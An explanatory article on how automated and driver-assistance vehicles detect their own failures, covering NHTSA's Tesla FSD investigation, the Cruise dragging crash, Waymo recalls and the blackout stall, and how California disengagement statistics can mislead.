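Most of what Tesla has told NHTSA is secret. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked the agency to permanently withhold the substance of its first response, arguing that competitors could use the details to improve their own systems and that "nefarious actors" could use them to smear the brand. It made a similar request for a July 2025 presentation on direct photon counting, a camera technique that Tesla has publicly said eliminates the degradation caused by glare. When Tesla answered a follow-up question that summer, NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) recorded that no public version existed.

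The competitive argument has some force, because thresholds and training data took money to develop and a rival could learn from them. It is weaker for a simple count of missed detections, which would be useful to drivers and hard for a competitor to turn into software.

Tesla's public defence of the camera-only design comes mainly from Musk. According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), Musk granted in private messages that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but argued that no such radar existed at the time and that ordinary radar made the combined system less safe. His argument is reasonable as far as driving goes, because low-resolution radar may register a bridge or a drinks can as an obstacle, and software that relies on that reading will brake unnecessarily.

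That argument is less convincing for self-detection. A radar too coarse to steer by might still reveal that the cameras have missed something large, and the software could respond to the disagreement with a warning instead of hard braking. That would still produce some false warnings, so tests would be needed to show how well it would have worked in the nine crashes.

Those tests may exist. Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers it relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras and now wants the underlying data. Electrek, which is strongly critical of Tesla, expects the document to show that radar catches hazards that cameras miss. The title suggests this, but the contents are not public.

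Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on "Radar Saves Us", photon counting and the individual crashes. The answers on unrecognisable conditions and missed detections were still due in August. By early December, NHTSA had not announced a recall or the end of the investigation, and no public version of the answers had appeared.

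### A defect case about driver assistance

In a November 2024 letter, Tesla describes FSD (Supervised) as a Level 2 driver assistance system. The driver remains responsible for watching the road, so the duties that bind automated driving systems (ADS) don't apply, and NHTSA is not accusing Tesla of breaking them. The agency is investigating under the general US law on vehicle safety defects, which can lead to a recall even if no rule required the defective part. NHTSA must complete an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, as Chakraborty (2026) explains in *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*.

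Defect law can therefore apply when a system fails to detect its own failure, a case that a rule of the form "if a failure is detected, warn" does not cover. If NHTSA concludes that the detector is defective, it will have treated the missed detection itself as the safety problem. But defect law works slowly and usually after people have been hurt. The engineering analysis began nearly 28 months after the fatal crash, and the cars stayed on the road in the meantime with whatever detector they had.

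The case is an imperfect guide to driverless cars because a human driver was supervising. The driver is an extra safeguard, so many of the detector's failures probably did no harm. But the driver may also rely on the warning and watch less closely when none comes. A driverless car has nobody to warn, so it has to respond to its own detection.

### The Cruise crash

A driverless car can detect that something has gone wrong and still respond in a way that makes it worse. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but ran over her, stopped, and then started moving again with her underneath.

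Cruise's lawyers, Quinn Emanuel, commissioned the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes, and published its analysis with their own report in January 2024. According to Exponent, the car's software detected the collision but had lost accurate track of the woman, and wrongly classified the crash as an impact on the side of the car. The car was programmed to pull over out of traffic after such an impact, and in doing so it dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching nearly 8 miles an hour.

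The woman's legs were visible to one of the car's side cameras throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not identify them as part of a person. According to Exponent, the car finally stopped because a diagnostic check registered one wheel turning at a different speed from the others. The check worked as a detector of wheel problems, although the woman had caused this one.

Pulling over is normally cautious, since it is one way to reach the minimal risk condition and a car that blocks a lane at night is a hazard. In this case, staying still was safest. Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

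A rule that requires a car to detect a failure and then perform a set manoeuvre leaves out the step between them. For a safe response,

P(right response, given a failure) = P(detection) × P(right diagnosis, given detection) × P(right response, given the right diagnosis).

If a car detects 95% of collisions, diagnoses 80% of those correctly and always responds properly to a correct diagnosis, it responds properly to 76% of all collisions. The figure would be slightly higher if the car occasionally did the right thing after a wrong diagnosis. An evaluator who counted only detections would record the Cruise crash as a success.

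California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In November 2023 Cruise recalled the collision detection software in 950 cars so that the cars would stay stopped after a similar crash.

### Driverless cars that miss trouble and cars that ask for help

In December 2025 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, recalled the software in about 3,000 driverless cars because they could drive past stopped school buses. American drivers must wait while a school bus's red lights flash, because children may be crossing in front of it. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 cases since the start of the school year, some after Waymo had already changed the software.

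Much of the evidence came from cameras that Austin's buses happened to carry, pointed at passing traffic. Most hazards have no such cameras. If the software does not recognise that it has misjudged the scene, the car will not report the error. Waymo's own recordings would contain the event, but someone would have to know which few seconds to look at.

A newer case is still only an allegation. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records that the agency opened a review in October of a petition about roughly 1,000 Tesla Robotaxis, which use an automated driving system. The petitioner supplied three video links, and nobody has reported a crash. NHTSA has not yet decided whether to investigate. School-zone limits often apply only at certain hours or while lights flash, so a car could read the sign's number correctly and still choose the wrong speed with high confidence.

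Waymo's cars detected a problem on 20 December 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. The company had designed them to request confirmation from a remote worker before crossing an intersection in a blackout. So many cars sent requests at once that the staff could not keep up, and cars stood still in traffic lanes and in the middle of intersections.

A blackout can sharply increase the number of remote workers a fleet needs. Suppose 800 cars each normally ask for help once an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds. About seven workers are then busy at any moment. If every car reaches a dark junction every three minutes and asks for help each time, the fleet needs about 133. A breast-screening programme can spread its referrals over the week, but in a blackout the requests all come within minutes. A company could prepare by letting the cars treat dark junctions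 as four-way stops without asking, but this would remove the human check when conditions are unusual.

The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* now requires a safety case for driverless vehicles to describe in advance what triggers a request for remote assistance and how long the response takes, including average and maximum communication delays. The rules also recognise that a remote assistant may alert a car that it needs to stop. This could cover some problems the car has missed, if the assistant is looking at that car at the time.

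A driverless vehicle can still endanger others after it stops. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports that the US Department of Transportation has urged developers to fix driverless vehicles that get in the way of police, fire engines and ambulances. A car that stops in front of a fire engine may meet its system's criteria for a minimal risk condition while increasing the risk to people in a burning house by delaying help.

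### Who noticed first in California's tests

Disengagement reports seem to be a better source because they include failures that didn't lead to crashes. For about a decade, California has required companies testing autonomous vehicles to report each time the technology detected a failure and switched off, and each time the test driver had to take over for safety. Dividing the number of system-initiated disengagements by the total gives the share that the system caught before the driver did.

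Two early sets of figures are unusually clear about who acted.

| Company and period | System disengaged | Driver took over | System's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, September 2014 to November 2015 | 272 | 69 | 80% |
| Apple, April 2017 to June 2018 | About 36,000 | About 40,000 | About 47% |

The figures don't show that Google's cars were better than Apple's at detecting their own failures, because the companies counted different things. Google's drivers took over much more often than the 69 times it reported. The company replayed the takeovers in a simulator and reported only those in which it judged that safety had been at stake. Apple, by its own account, told drivers to take over whenever the car met a situation beyond its proven ability, and reported all of these takeovers.

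In July 2018 Apple began counting only "important" disengagements, those that might have led to a safety problem or a traffic violation. It then reported 28 in about 56,000 miles. Its reported rate fell roughly a thousandfold, mainly because of the change in counting.

Even with one definition, the system's share of reported disengagements differs from its detection rate. Suppose a test fleet has 200 real failures. The system detects 100, the driver catches another 60, and nobody notices the last 40. The system also disengages 200 times needlessly, and drivers take over 140 times out of caution. The company reports 300 disengagements by the system and 200 by drivers, so the system's share is 60%, but it detected only half of the real failures. If more nervous drivers added 200 needless takeovers, the share would fall to 43% with no change in the software. If the system gave more false alarms,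 the share would rise.

The test driver's reaction time also affects how many failures the system appears to detect. A good driver brakes as soon as the car seems to be heading for trouble, and gets credit for catching the problem even if the system would have raised an alarm half a second later. The same system would look better with a less attentive driver, because it would have time to raise the alarm first.

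Google's 80% in the table is also compatible with very different detection rates for severe failures. In simulations, 13 of the 69 driver takeovers would have ended with the car touching another object if the driver had not taken over. Google did not report the equivalent number for its 272 system disengagements. If it was 100, the system caught 88% of the failures that would have led to contact. If it was 10, the system caught 43%, and if it was zero, the system caught none.

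Disengagement reports leave out much of the driving that matters now. A driverless car has no test driver to take over, and companies do not file them for commercial service. The California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the older version of the rules, also excludes vehicles with driver assistance that need a person's constant control or active monitoring. California therefore receives no report when a Tesla driver takes over from FSD (Supervised) in fog.

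The 2026 rules change the unit of measurement to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". They define this as a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving on a sustained basis, including cases in which its performance is "degraded or inhibited". Cameras blinded by low sun could count, but misreading a single pedestrian might not, since the system could be reliable again a second later. A takeover by a cautious driver would count only if a malfunction caused it.

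This is an improvement in one respect, because the number depends less directly on how nervous the driver is. But a company can report only the failures that somebody or something noticed. The new figures also aren't comparable with the old ones, so a fall in the count between 2025 and 2027 could come entirely from the change in definition.

### The successes that leave no record

A crash investigation starts from cases in which self-detection, if it was needed, did not prevent a crash. It therefore can't show how often self-detection worked. Take two imaginary fleets, each with nine crashes in which the driver got no timely warning:

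| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Times the cameras were dangerously impaired | 10,000 | 200 |
| Timely warnings | 9,100 | 20 |
| No timely warning | 900 | 180 |
| Crashes after no timely warning | 9 | 9 |
| Detection rate | 91% | 10% |

An investigator who saw only the crashes would have the same nine reports from fleet A as from fleet B. The nine Tesla crashes are enough to show that the detector can fail in ordinary fog, dust and glare, which a defect investigation needs to establish first. They don't show whether Tesla's detector is more like fleet A's or fleet B's.

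Mileage helps only a little in judging how well the cars detect impaired cameras. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the miles driven each month in each mode, from which it could calculate crashes per million miles with FSD engaged. But a mile at noon in clear weather hardly tests the detector, and drivers may switch FSD off in fog. Judging the detector requires the number of times the cameras were impaired, and a count of the cars' own alarms would leave out the times the detector missed. NHTSA allows for this by requesting data on crashes in which a later analysis found poor visibility or a driver alleged it, as well as those in which the car detected it.

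In a case brought by *The Washington Post*, a federal judge ruled that Tesla's hardware and software versions and the written accounts of its crashes can stay confidential (Mealey's, *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records*, 2026). The judge was not persuaded that data on the conditions in which the systems are designed to work can stay confidential too. Without the software versions, outsiders can't tell whether a car that crashed had the updated detector, or check whether the update helped.

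Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported further deaths in crashes where one of Tesla's systems was engaged, and redactions in the federal records again limited what the public could learn. Engagement alone doesn't establish that the system caused the crash, let alone that a detector failed. The driver may have ignored a good warning, or another car may have left no time to react.

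A manufacturer whose cars upload recordings could estimate the missing detection rate. It could use time, position and direction of travel to pick journeys on which a car was driving straight towards a low sun, so that the choice didn't depend on the detector. People could then label 2,000 moments in which glare had hidden the road. If the detector had given a timely alert in 1,500 of them, its detection rate in glare would be 75%, give or take two percentage points. A similar sample of clear moments would give the false alarm rate. Fog would be harder to sample, because weather stations may be miles from the road, and dust would be harder still.
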